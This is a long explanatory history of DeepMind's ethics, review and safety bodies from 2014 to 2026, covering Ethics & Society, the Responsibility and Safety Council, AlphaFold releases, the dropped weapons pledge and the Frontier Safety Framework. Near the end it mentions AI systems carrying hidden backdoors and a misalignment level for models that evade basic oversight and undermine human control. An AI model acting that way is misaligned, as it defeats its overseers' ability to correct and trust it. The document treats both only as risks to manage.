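# Ethics, policy and responsibility leadership at DeepMind, 2017 to 2026

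## The Ethics & Society unit and its fellows, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis still in charge.

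Since its sale to Google, DeepMind has had a series of bodies responsible for addressing the social effects and dangers of its work. The first was a board whose members the company never named. A research unit with well-known outside advisers followed in 2017, then an internal review council, and then staff and written procedures for severe risks. In August 2026 Google decided to move the responsibility team out of DeepMind. These bodies differed a good deal in size and purpose, and it is useful to compare what each could decide.

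### The unnamed board and the hospital records

DeepMind needed rich backers from the start. Hassabis first mentioned the company in public at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the investor Peter Thiel funded. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a long feature on the struggle to control DeepMind's work, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. A few years later Google bought DeepMind, provided far more money, and promised an ethics board as part of the sale.

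Very little is known about that board. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on it, and critics attacked the secrecy. In October 2017 Suleyman said the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he put 10 to 30 years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret*. If that was its whole remit, the board did not cover DeepMind's work at the time.

DeepMind's work at the time included handling hospital records. On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. The agreement gave DeepMind about 1.6 million partial patient records to process, with information that identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*.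 The purpose was to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury and alerting staff. *New Scientist* magazine investigated the arrangement in 2016, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, took up the case.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Among other shortcomings, the trust had not adequately informed patients that the test would use their data, as the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explained. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and show how it would respect patients' confidentiality in any future trial. It also had to complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit, which the ICO could publish. The ICO took no action against Google, as Science|Business' *UK regulator faults sharing of patient data in Google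 trial* (2017) noted, so DeepMind's reputation suffered but it received no penalty.

DeepMind had one outside check on this work. In February 2016 it had set up an independent panel of nine experts to review its projects with the NHS. Because the panel had a specific subject to review, it is a helpful comparison for what came next.

### A unit for research

DeepMind launched Ethics & Society on 3 October 2017, three months after the regulator's ruling. The unit had been in preparation for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), so work on it began in about April 2016, more than a year before the ruling. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) linked the launch to the controversy in its headline. The early start makes it less likely that the launch was simply damage control after the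 ruling, but the New Scientist investigation also dates from 2016, so the affair may still have encouraged the planning.

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit together. Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg, the former Deputy Prime Minister, before moving into corporate policy work. Accounts of her previous job differ. SiliconANGLE reported that she had led public policy for Google's European business, while AI Business described her as a policy manager at DeepMind. Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy.

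The unit started with eight full-time staff and planned to have about 25 within a year. Its launch post, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), gave it two jobs, which were to help the people who build AI act on ethical principles and to help the public foresee what AI would do and steer the results. The post also set out the premise that all applications of AI should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. It left what this would require in practice as a matter for research.

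Five principles went with the launch. The co-leads had worked them out with the unit's advisers, other academics and civil society groups. In the summary that TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* gave, they ran roughly as follows:

1. Developers should build technology in ways that serve the global social and environmental good.
2. Research should be rigorous and rest on evidence.
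3. Research should be transparent and open, including about who funds it.
4. The work should include a diversity of voices.
5. Public opinion should have a part in all developments.

Four of these concern how to do research and whom to involve in it. Only the first directly concerns what a company builds, and it is too broad to rule out any particular project. A reviewer could have used it to argue for or against the Royal Free agreement, since early warning of kidney failure is plainly a social good.

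The research agenda had six areas, including privacy, transparency and fairness; economic impact; governance and accountability; the management of AI risk; and morality and values in AI. The unit would publish its research online and in full from early 2018, and would also pay for outside research. It had nine partner institutions, including the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as The Verge Today's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017) reported.

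### What the fellows could do

A group of six outside advisers, the Fellows, drew more attention than any other part of the plan. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) named all six. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whom the newspaper called a physicist, directed the Future of Humanity Institute and had written *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Edward Felten of Princeton worked on computer science and public affairs. Christiana Figueres brought experience of climate diplomacy.

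The other three came from economics or related fields. Diane Coyle was a professor of economics at the University of Manchester. Jeffrey Sachs directed Columbia University's Earth Institute and advised the United Nations. James Manyika was a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey and chaired its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. He later joined Google as senior vice president for research, technology and society, according to Stanford HAI's *Distinguished Fellows*. The fellows as a group were a strong choice for thinking about automation, global agreements or the distant future. None of them came from medicine or spoke for patients, which is a little odd for a company that had just been through the Royal Free affair.

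Legassick and Harding described the Fellows' role as "advice and guidance", and valued them for their expertise and the variety of their views. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* likewise described the role as feedback and guidance. BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* used the word "oversight" but described no mechanism for it. The launch post did not give the Fellows a vote on projects, a right to see internal documents or a procedure for publishing a disagreement.

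The Fellows' terms of appointment protected their independence. They were unpaid and signed no non-disclosure agreements, according to Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit*. An adviser on those terms can resign and publicly explain why, which a company has to take seriously. But companies do not usually show confidential plans to people who are free to repeat them, so the Fellows were probably told less than they would have been under non-disclosure agreements.

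By the end of 2017, DeepMind had a board whose members were unknown to outsiders and a group of publicly named Fellows who could only advise.

### Lectures, a citizens' jury and grants

The unit's first product was a series of public lectures with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The Royal Society (2017) announced the series on 4 October 2017, the day after the unit's launch. It had found that only one in ten people in Britain recognised the term "machine learning", and it wanted a better-informed public debate.

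The series, *You and AI*, ran through 2018. Hassabis opened it on 30 April with a talk on the history and frontiers of AI. The Royal Society (2018) then announced talks by Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist, on algorithmic fairness; Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, on how biased data contributes to inequality; and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on work. Dwork said that computer scientists had not yet agreed on what fairness is, let alone how to achieve it, because there is no agreed record of fair behaviour to check a system against. The season was to end with larger events in Manchester and London, where the audience could ask questions.

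DeepMind deserves some credit for funding lectures in which scholars explained the harms AI can do, but lectures have little influence on what a laboratory builds.

The work with the RSA, a British charity devoted to social improvement, went further by asking members of the public for a verdict. In its first report on the project, the RSA thanked DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme for its support, and Brittany Smith of DeepMind by name, which links the project to the unit. The charity convened a citizens' jury of between 25 and 29 people, whom a market research firm picked to resemble the population of England and Wales. The jurors met for four days spread over several months of 2018, heard from experts and worked through scenarios. They had to say under what conditions, if any, it is right to use automated decision systems, which are computer systems that make or inform decisions about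 individuals.

The RSA published the results in October 2019 in *Democratising decisions about technology*. Jurors supported such systems in the health service, which they trusted, but worried that patient data might be used for other purposes, such as decisions on insurance claims. They trusted the police less and wanted a human to keep some control over decisions such as whom to stop and search. In hiring, they feared that nobody would be able to explain a rejection. In all these fields, they asked for a legal requirement to explain decisions, a right of appeal, and independent audits.

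A jury of that size cannot measure public opinion, so the RSA also ran a survey, in which YouGov questioned 2,074 adults in April 2018. Only 32% knew that organisations use AI to make decisions, and 9% knew of its use in criminal justice. The RSA reported that once respondents had heard about it, 60% opposed its use in both criminal justice and recruitment. The jury showed what people ask for after they have had time to learn about the subject. The organisers' influence on the jury's findings is a real concern, because the facilitators wrote the summaries on which the report is based, though jurors had the chance to correct them. DeepMind's influence is less of a concern because, although it commissioned and funded the jury, it had no part in devising or running it.

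The demand for outside audits is the finding that least fits the unit's own design. Citizens in a consultation that DeepMind paid for said a credible audit must be external and independent. Ethics & Society, as its founders described it, offered no such audit of DeepMind.

The unit's other main activity was funding universities. DeepMind's later summary, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, mentions unrestricted grants to several universities that worked on AI ethics, along with the RSA and Royal Society projects. It also distinguishes the unit from the technical safety researchers, who work on making systems behave as their designers intend, and this distinction is worth keeping. DeepMind also signed public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons and helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry body, but crediting the unit with either would overstate its role.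 DeepMind described the unit's staff as ethicists and policy researchers who worked closely with its AI researchers to understand the effects of technical advances and reduce the risks.

### Reputation or restraint

Quartz criticized the unit on the day it launched. It argued that technology companies had spent a year making a show of their commitment to ethics and had produced little of value. Its example was the Partnership on AI, which it said had done almost nothing for months except repost its board members on Twitter. More damagingly, Quartz saw no sign that DeepMind's new unit would examine the company's own work.

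SiliconANGLE was more optimistic. It expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind and thought an in-house team could steer the company away from another misuse of data. Both readings were guesses, but Quartz's was closer to the text of the announcement. Legassick and Harding did hope "to challenge assumptions—including our own", but that depended entirely on whether colleagues chose to listen.

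Suleyman accepted that premise and presented it as a strength. He said the company was trying to surround its engineers and researchers with people who had insight into the consequences of their technology, according to Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit*. This defence has some merit, because an ethicist who sits near the engineers may change a design months before any review board would see it. But such a change will leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

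The grants raised a different worry. The New Statesman (2019) looked at company money in university research on AI ethics and asked the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, about its funders. The institute published the names of its corporate supporters but refused to disclose the size of individual grants from Google. DeepMind replied that it was proud to have supported Oxford through several "unrestricted donations". The donor of an unrestricted gift cannot dictate the research topic, but scholars may still go easy on a company whose next gift they would like to have. Secrecy about the sums also fits badly with the unit's principle of openness about funding.

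### The end of the unit and the failed bid for independence

Harding was still co-lead when DeepMind recorded *AI for everyone*, a podcast episode on ethics whose web page recommends a museum exhibition open until October 2020. The unit's name also continued to appear in recruitment. An undated advertisement, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, sought someone to build ethical guidelines for life sciences research and recommend ways to reduce risk in particular projects. This is closer to a reviewer's work than anything in the 2017 announcement. A second undated notice, DeepMind's *Ethics Research Scientist*, described a team that supported "training and review processes". The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), a directory entry, lists the unit as "put to rest" but gives no closing date. An internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, came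 to review DeepMind's own projects.

In April 2019 Google also cancelled an external advisory council on advanced technology after protests over some of the people it had chosen. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed reports later that month that Google was dissolving the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. That panel was the only outside body whose job was to review work DeepMind was doing.

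Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a much stronger safeguard, a legal structure that would give the laboratory more autonomy from Google. One proposal was to give it the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. According to a press account reproduced in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a 2023 forum post, Google refused and pointed to the amount of money it had put into DeepMind.

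The outcome became public in May 2021. Hassabis had told staff on a video call the month before that the effort was over, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*. He added that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Suleyman, who had announced his departure from DeepMind in December 2019 and then moved to Google, sat on that board.

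This settled a question the Fellows had never been able to influence. A separate legal structure might have let DeepMind refuse Google something. A board of Google executives could stop a project, which gave it more power than anything Ethics & Society had, but it would be acting on Google's behalf.

### Harding's case for politics

Harding set out her own view of who should govern AI at greater length in *AI Needs You*, which Princeton University Press published in 2024. Part of that view was already in the 2017 launch post, where she and Legassick wrote that technology is not value-neutral and that people have to fight for good outcomes and build them in from the beginning. They placed that duty first on technologists, guided by society's priorities. In the book, Harding argues that society should take the lead in deciding what AI is for and whom it serves, and she addresses citizens and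 politicians at least as much as engineers.

In *AI needs you*, Harding (2024) compares AI with the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet, and rejects the more common comparison with the atomic bomb. Judging by the book's chapters, each example shows a different kind of political work. The space race produced the United Nations Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which rival powers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. IVF led to the Warnock Commission, the British inquiry whose proposals became the basis of a lasting settlement on embryo research. The internet gets two chapters, covering the years before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It grew into a global system that no single country or company controls, partly because of choices made in the United States.

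She draws a lesson about process from these precedents. She wants government to take its role seriously, companies to accept ethical limits, and the public to insist on being heard. She does not propose a particular law or agency for AI, and she grants that each precedent fits AI only in part.

Reviewers liked the history in *AI Needs You* but disagreed about whether anyone could repeat it. John Thornhill of the Financial Times praised her as "bilingual in politics and tech". Fernandez Rysavy (2025) recommended the book for teaching business ethics and took its cases as evidence that broad coalitions can shape policy, but acknowledged that such efforts might seem out of reach in a polarised society. The Irish Tech News reviewer admired the analysis but came away "a little depressed", thinking of the 2024 American presidential campaign.

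Harding's examples are a fair answer on polarisation, since the space treaty was a product of the Cold War. They are less reassuring about companies. Governments negotiated the treaty and Parliament turned the Warnock proposals into law, so in both cases people outside the laboratory had the authority to bind those inside it, which the unit Harding had led at DeepMind did not have.

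## Lila Ibrahim, Helen King and the internal review council, 2018 to 2025

By 2018, while Ethics & Society was still running lectures and a citizens' jury, an internal group at DeepMind had begun meeting regularly to review the laboratory's projects. DeepMind now calls it the Responsibility and Safety Council. Because its members were employees, they could see confidential plans that the Fellows probably could not. Two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, later chaired it.

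### The two chairs

Ibrahim joined in 2018 as DeepMind's first chief operating officer. Hassabis (2018) introduced her in *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level* as a former Intel chip designer who later ran operations at Coursera, an online education company. In a July 2025 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, she recalled that she had no background in AI and spent 50 hours in interviews before accepting the job.

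Her job had grown considerably by 2025, when it covered legal affairs, communications, partnerships, government relations, ethics and responsibility, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Lila Ibrahim*. In the podcast, she also listed frontier safety and the central operations that bring DeepMind's research and products to market. An executive with that much authority can get a safety problem taken seriously, but one who is also responsible for bringing products to market has reasons to want a launch to go ahead.

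King joined DeepMind in its early years. She was senior director of responsibility when Robertson (2024) interviewed her for *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King*, and she later became vice president for responsibility.

### How a project reaches the council

The council seems to have started under another name. In September 2022, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), which Ibrahim co-wrote, described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. A year later, in a letter to the British government ahead of its AI Safety Summit, Google DeepMind said its Responsibility and Safety Council had been holding regular reviews for more than five years (*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, 2023). The two accounts almost certainly describe the same body, and they put its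 start no later than October 2018.

Accounts of the council's membership differ slightly. In 2022 the council consisted of rotating experts, including machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. The 2023 letter describes a rotating set of senior leaders who represent the laboratory's teams and functions. The members may have become more senior, or DeepMind may have described the same people in grander terms. Neither account mentions outside members.

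The letter also has the fullest description of the procedure. A team called Responsible Development and Innovation talks to researchers who want to build or update a model and works out whether the model could pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document that sets out the model's particular risks and benefits, how they might come about, and what the developers plan to do about the risks. They revise it at several stages of the work, sometimes with help from outside experts.

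DeepMind also tests its leading models. In 2023 its tests for language models covered harmful content and fairness, and it was still developing tests for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. By July 2025 it was testing for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for severe risks. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a version of Google's main AI model, a group outside the development team ran the tests that informed release decisions and kept the test data from the developers. This separation matters because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

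The council then considers the assessment and the test results against Google's AI Principles. It can recommend that the work go ahead or stop, and it can attach conditions or ask for new research. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) recounts that the council's review of early models that handled images as well as text showed that DeepMind needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. DeepMind also gives the council some credit for SynthID, the company's tool for watermarking AI-generated content.

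### Advice or decision

DeepMind has been inconsistent about whether the council can block anything. The 2023 letter says the council "makes recommendations". *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on an image generator, says the council reviews a model before launch "to make release decisions", which would mean that the council itself decides. The *Gemini 2.5* report a year later says the council informs release decisions, so presumably somebody else makes them. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council as advising and partnering with research and product teams. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that it reviews assessments and puts safeguards into effect.

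Most of this wording suggests an advisory body, and the Imagen sentence may just be loosely drafted. Google also had its own reviewers. The 2023 letter mentions a Responsible AI Council, which Google set up to assess novel and high-risk issues and which included senior executives. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executive reviewers look at the test results and remaining risks "before making a launch decision". Google therefore probably made the final decision on models going into its products.

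Advice can still influence a research team, which would be unwise to ignore a group that the chief operating officer chairs. But this influence depends on who the chair is, and a new chair could lose it even if the rules stayed the same.

All of this comes from the company's own account. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote, without giving examples, that reviewers regularly suggested research to "change or slow". None of these documents names a project that the council turned down, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has done so.

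DeepMind's second internal council is the AGI Safety Council. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews DeepMind's current models and projects, while Legg's council focuses on extreme harm from systems that may exist later. The two work together when a project touches on AGI. The AGI Safety Council's subject is close to that of the ethics board Google promised in 2014, but its leader is publicly known, unlike that board's.

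### The AlphaFold review

The best-documented review is of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Biologists had worked on this problem for 50 years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict structures that experiments have only just revealed. While preparing for the 2020 contest, DeepMind's researchers realised that AlphaFold might be good enough to change biology, and that they would have to decide how to share it.

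Many of the risks were beyond DeepMind's expertise, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

The most serious risk was that someone would use the system to do harm with proteins, by accident or on purpose. The concern was reasonable. TIME reported in 2022 that researchers at a drug discovery company had found that small changes to their own algorithm would let it generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX. After talking to the specialists, DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because an attacker would still face many practical barriers, but that future advances would need their own careful evaluation. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free and widespread access.

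The specialists also persuaded DeepMind to keep AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, which it had considered leaving out, and to label them clearly. These predictions proved useful because a low score is a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). Out of concern for fairness, the advisers also urged DeepMind to give extra help to underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect poorer countries.

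The committee endorsed a set of releases on this basis. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open source code. It also opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body. The database first covered every protein in the human body and later more than 200 million structures, with prominent labels for high and low confidence. DeepMind also partnered with groups that work on neglected diseases. Hassabis told TIME that the assessment had found that "the benefits far outweigh any risks". In September 2022 DeepMind said it knew of no misuse.

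The review was good because DeepMind asked people who knew more than it did, changed the release in response, and published its reasons. But it was also an easy case, since the advice was in line with DeepMind's interest in scientific prestige. It doesn't show what happens when reviewers dislike something Google wants to sell.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in May 2024, was a harder case. It also predicted how different molecules interact. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts this time, including specialists in virology and national security, and a council of senior internal experts reviewed the assessment and gave feedback. The company restricted access at launch, and scientists objected. In July 2024, an opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology argued that biosecurity could not easily explain the restrictions. DeepMind had released the code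 for AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, and had held back only the parts it thought unsafe. By February 2025, Google was describing AlphaFold 3's code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as open.

### The AI Principles and the dropped pledge

In 2022 DeepMind still cited its own Operating Principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance technology. It called them consistent with Google's rules. Its later accounts of the council refer to Google's AI Principles.

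The 2018 version of these had seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. It also named four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

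Unlike the ban on weapons, the first of these had a large exception, since Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles around bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The new version's main commitment is to pursue AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

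This changed the council's job. In 2024 a reviewer could settle a review by objecting that the project was a weapon. A year later the same reviewer would have to show that the project's harms outweighed its benefits, and its supporters would count national security among those benefits. That argument is much harder to win, especially for a group that mostly gives advice.

DeepMind's policy staff were still citing its pledges against lethal autonomous weapons in September 2024, in Belias's slides *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. Google's rewrite did not cancel these pledges, but they cover far less than the old ban did.

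### The staff letter and what followed

Some DeepMind staff already thought Google was breaking the old rules. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, called on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME obtained the letter and reported on it that August. The signatories cited reports about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google sold cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry.

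When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. They had hoped an ethics board would govern its use, but the board met only once.

The signatories demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new governance body to prevent such use in future. The existing council reviewed DeepMind's own research, projects and collaborations, so a contract that Google's cloud division signed with a government would not obviously come before it.

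Ibrahim answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. She added that Google's record on safe and responsible AI was the reason she had joined and stayed.

Ibrahim told staff what DeepMind would build, which did not address their complaint about what Google sold. The terms of service were the relevant safeguard, but Google workers had told TIME that the company has limited insight into how government customers use its systems, so it may be unable to tell when one breaks the terms. Google replied publicly that Nimbus was for ordinary government work and was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. Three months after the letter, Google had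 met none of the demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter. Eight months after the staff meeting, it dropped the pledge that Ibrahim's assurance had echoed.

The dispute grew in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, and several said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

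In May, staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people tied to DeepMind's London office. Nolan reported that 98% had backed the bid in a vote, but only members of one of the unions took part. Staff also asked Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics oversight body and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The first staff letter, two years earlier, had also called for a body with the power to refuse military work. DeepMind replied that the request was at an early stage and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

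### What Ibrahim and King have said about governing AI

In 2023 Ibrahim was one of more than 350 people who signed a statement warning that AI posed a risk of extinction. Two years later, in the Masters of Scale interview, she described risks including bias, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and the long-term question of who controls the technology and whose values it follows.

Ibrahim has spoken most about consulting outsiders. She said DeepMind had brought experts into the AlphaFold decision to avoid "getting stuck in our own insider bias", and that builders should develop AI with communities so that it does not simply happen to them. Under her approach, the company consults widely and then makes the decisions itself, whereas Harding would have society make them.

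International cooperation matters to her because an AI model is available worldwide on release, whereas computers and the internet needed hardware and infrastructure before they could reach a new country. "There are no borders", she said in *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024). DeepMind's position on regulation is clearer than hers. In its 2023 letter, the company asked for proportionate, risk-based rules and common principles across countries, and praised British regulators for trying not to stifle innovation unnecessarily.

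Ibrahim spoke frankly about releasing unfinished products, telling Masters of Scale that "this isn't perfect technology", that problems may occur, and that the company then has to respond and learn quickly. She also said responsibility "should never be a bolt-on", because a new model can reach millions of people at once. These views are in some tension, because if a flawed model reaches that many people at once, even a quick correction comes after the harm. Google partly addresses this by releasing models in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users.

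King's public remarks are more technical. In her 2024 interview with Robertson, she discussed how far the field still had to go in learning to evaluate its own systems. She also thought people needed to agree on a definition of "red-teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. These were candid remarks from a co-chair of the council, which relies on these tests when it advises on a release.

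Ibrahim changed jobs in 2026 to become DeepMind's first chief AI readiness officer, Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*. She now leads teams that work with governments, schools and civil society to prepare the world for more powerful AI, according to *Lila Ibrahim*, a profile by Team4Tech, the charity she co-founded. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that she was sceptical of predictions such as Elon Musk's that money will not matter by 2036.

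## Allan Dafoe and the rules for severe risks, 2021 to 2026

The Responsibility and Safety Council weighs a project's benefits against its harms, which leaves a lot to its members' judgement. DeepMind wanted more definite rules for the most severe dangers, so in May 2024 it published the Frontier Safety Framework, a written procedure that specifies dangerous abilities in advance and links test results to protections. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied how much control people have over technological change, helped lead that work.

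### From outside adviser to employee

Dafoe worked at Yale and Oxford and founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group whose former staff hold senior posts in AI policy. He was informally advising Hassabis and Legg when he left GovAI for DeepMind in 2021. In February 2025 he told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he moved because he thought his advice would be more useful if he could see the decisions they faced.

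Published accounts give his title as either director of Frontier Safety and Governance or director of Frontier Strategy and Governance. The first is right for early 2025, when he used that name for his team in the interview. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as Gemini. The small team tested for dangerous capabilities and planned how to manage them, advised on rules and institutions, and tried to anticipate problems on the way to AGI.

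Dafoe believes that at turning points in history a great deal depends on who is involved and what ideas they bring. He admired Hassabis and Legg for their judgement and their concern about safety, and wanted to strengthen leaders like them. This kind of influence lasts only while executives keep listening to him.

### Competition and the room for choice

Dafoe's early academic work asked who controls technological change, if anyone does. He thinks a push in one direction often produces a push back, so it is a mistake to see history as the sum of everyone's efforts. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. The number of transistors on a chip has risen so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead, regardless of what any one of them decided.

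Dafoe's explanation is competition. A new technology only opens a door, he told 80,000 Hours, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore an invention for a while, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Japan, for example, had limited its technological development for centuries when American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade. Within 15 years it was transforming itself to catch up.

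Many sociologists and historians of technology reject this kind of argument. When they study how an invention such as the bicycle developed, they find people with competing visions, many dead ends, and nothing that made the modern design inevitable. Applied to AI, the objection is that describing AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the agency to imagine a different future. It also gives companies an excuse, because they can say a rival would have built the same thing anyway.

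Dafoe replied that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, and should put their effort where it will last, not where the system will cancel it out. He thinks design is one place where effort can last. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to suppress riots, and the recommendation systems of social networks affect how people argue today.

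This is good advice for a campaigner, but it doesn't settle who decides which outcomes are fixed. DeepMind is one of the competitors, and it benefits if the public thinks nobody can stop the race. Harding's example of the Outer Space Treaty is useful because intense military competition did not prevent that treaty. Dafoe could accept the example, since he also wants governments to coordinate internationally and doesn't think individual companies' policies will be enough.

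### Cooperation between machines

Dafoe helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. In the interview he discussed what he calls the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. If AI gets better at cooperating as it gets more capable, AGI might solve humanity's coordination problems by itself, and developers would only need to make it safe.

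He gave several reasons for doubt. People can usually guess what others want because they share a biology and much of a culture, but an AI's goals could be very strange. An AI could also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. Letting two systems inspect each other's workings would not fully solve this, because they might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

Cooperation can also hurt whoever is left out. Criminals cooperate at other people's expense, and AI systems that deal with each other much faster than with people might leave people behind. Dafoe still thinks making AI more cooperative would probably do more good than harm, for roughly the reasons that trade does, but he calls this a hypothesis and wants researchers to test it.

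Dafoe argues for controlling the best models partly because training costs fall quickly. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the cost of training a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold in two years. A model that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Dangerous abilities therefore spread, but by then the best models will be more capable. Dafoe hopes that responsible developers will control those models and use them to defend against misuse of older ones. He accepts that this works badly where attack is much cheaper than defence, as with biological weapons.

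### How the framework works

The latest version of the framework is 3.1, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out in April 2026. It is built on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define one, staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm and then identify the minimum abilities it would need. There are five:

- In chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, the model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.
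- In cybersecurity, it gives that much help with high-impact attacks.
- In harmful manipulation, it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result.
- In AI research, its use has made progress substantially faster than the historical rate.
- Also in AI research, it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

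Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which apply to significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN threats, and the other covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model reaches the misalignment TCL if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

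The process has five steps:

1. Staff identify risks and write specific scenarios for each.
2. They run "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to a threshold. They give it tools and extra computing power, because a weak test setup could miss an ability that users would later find. Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly below it, to catch a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
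3. They add protections. Some prevent theft of the model's weights, and others limit what users can do with it, such as training it to refuse requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts.
4. They assess the risk that remains. For a model that has reached a CCL they must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.
5. Google decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

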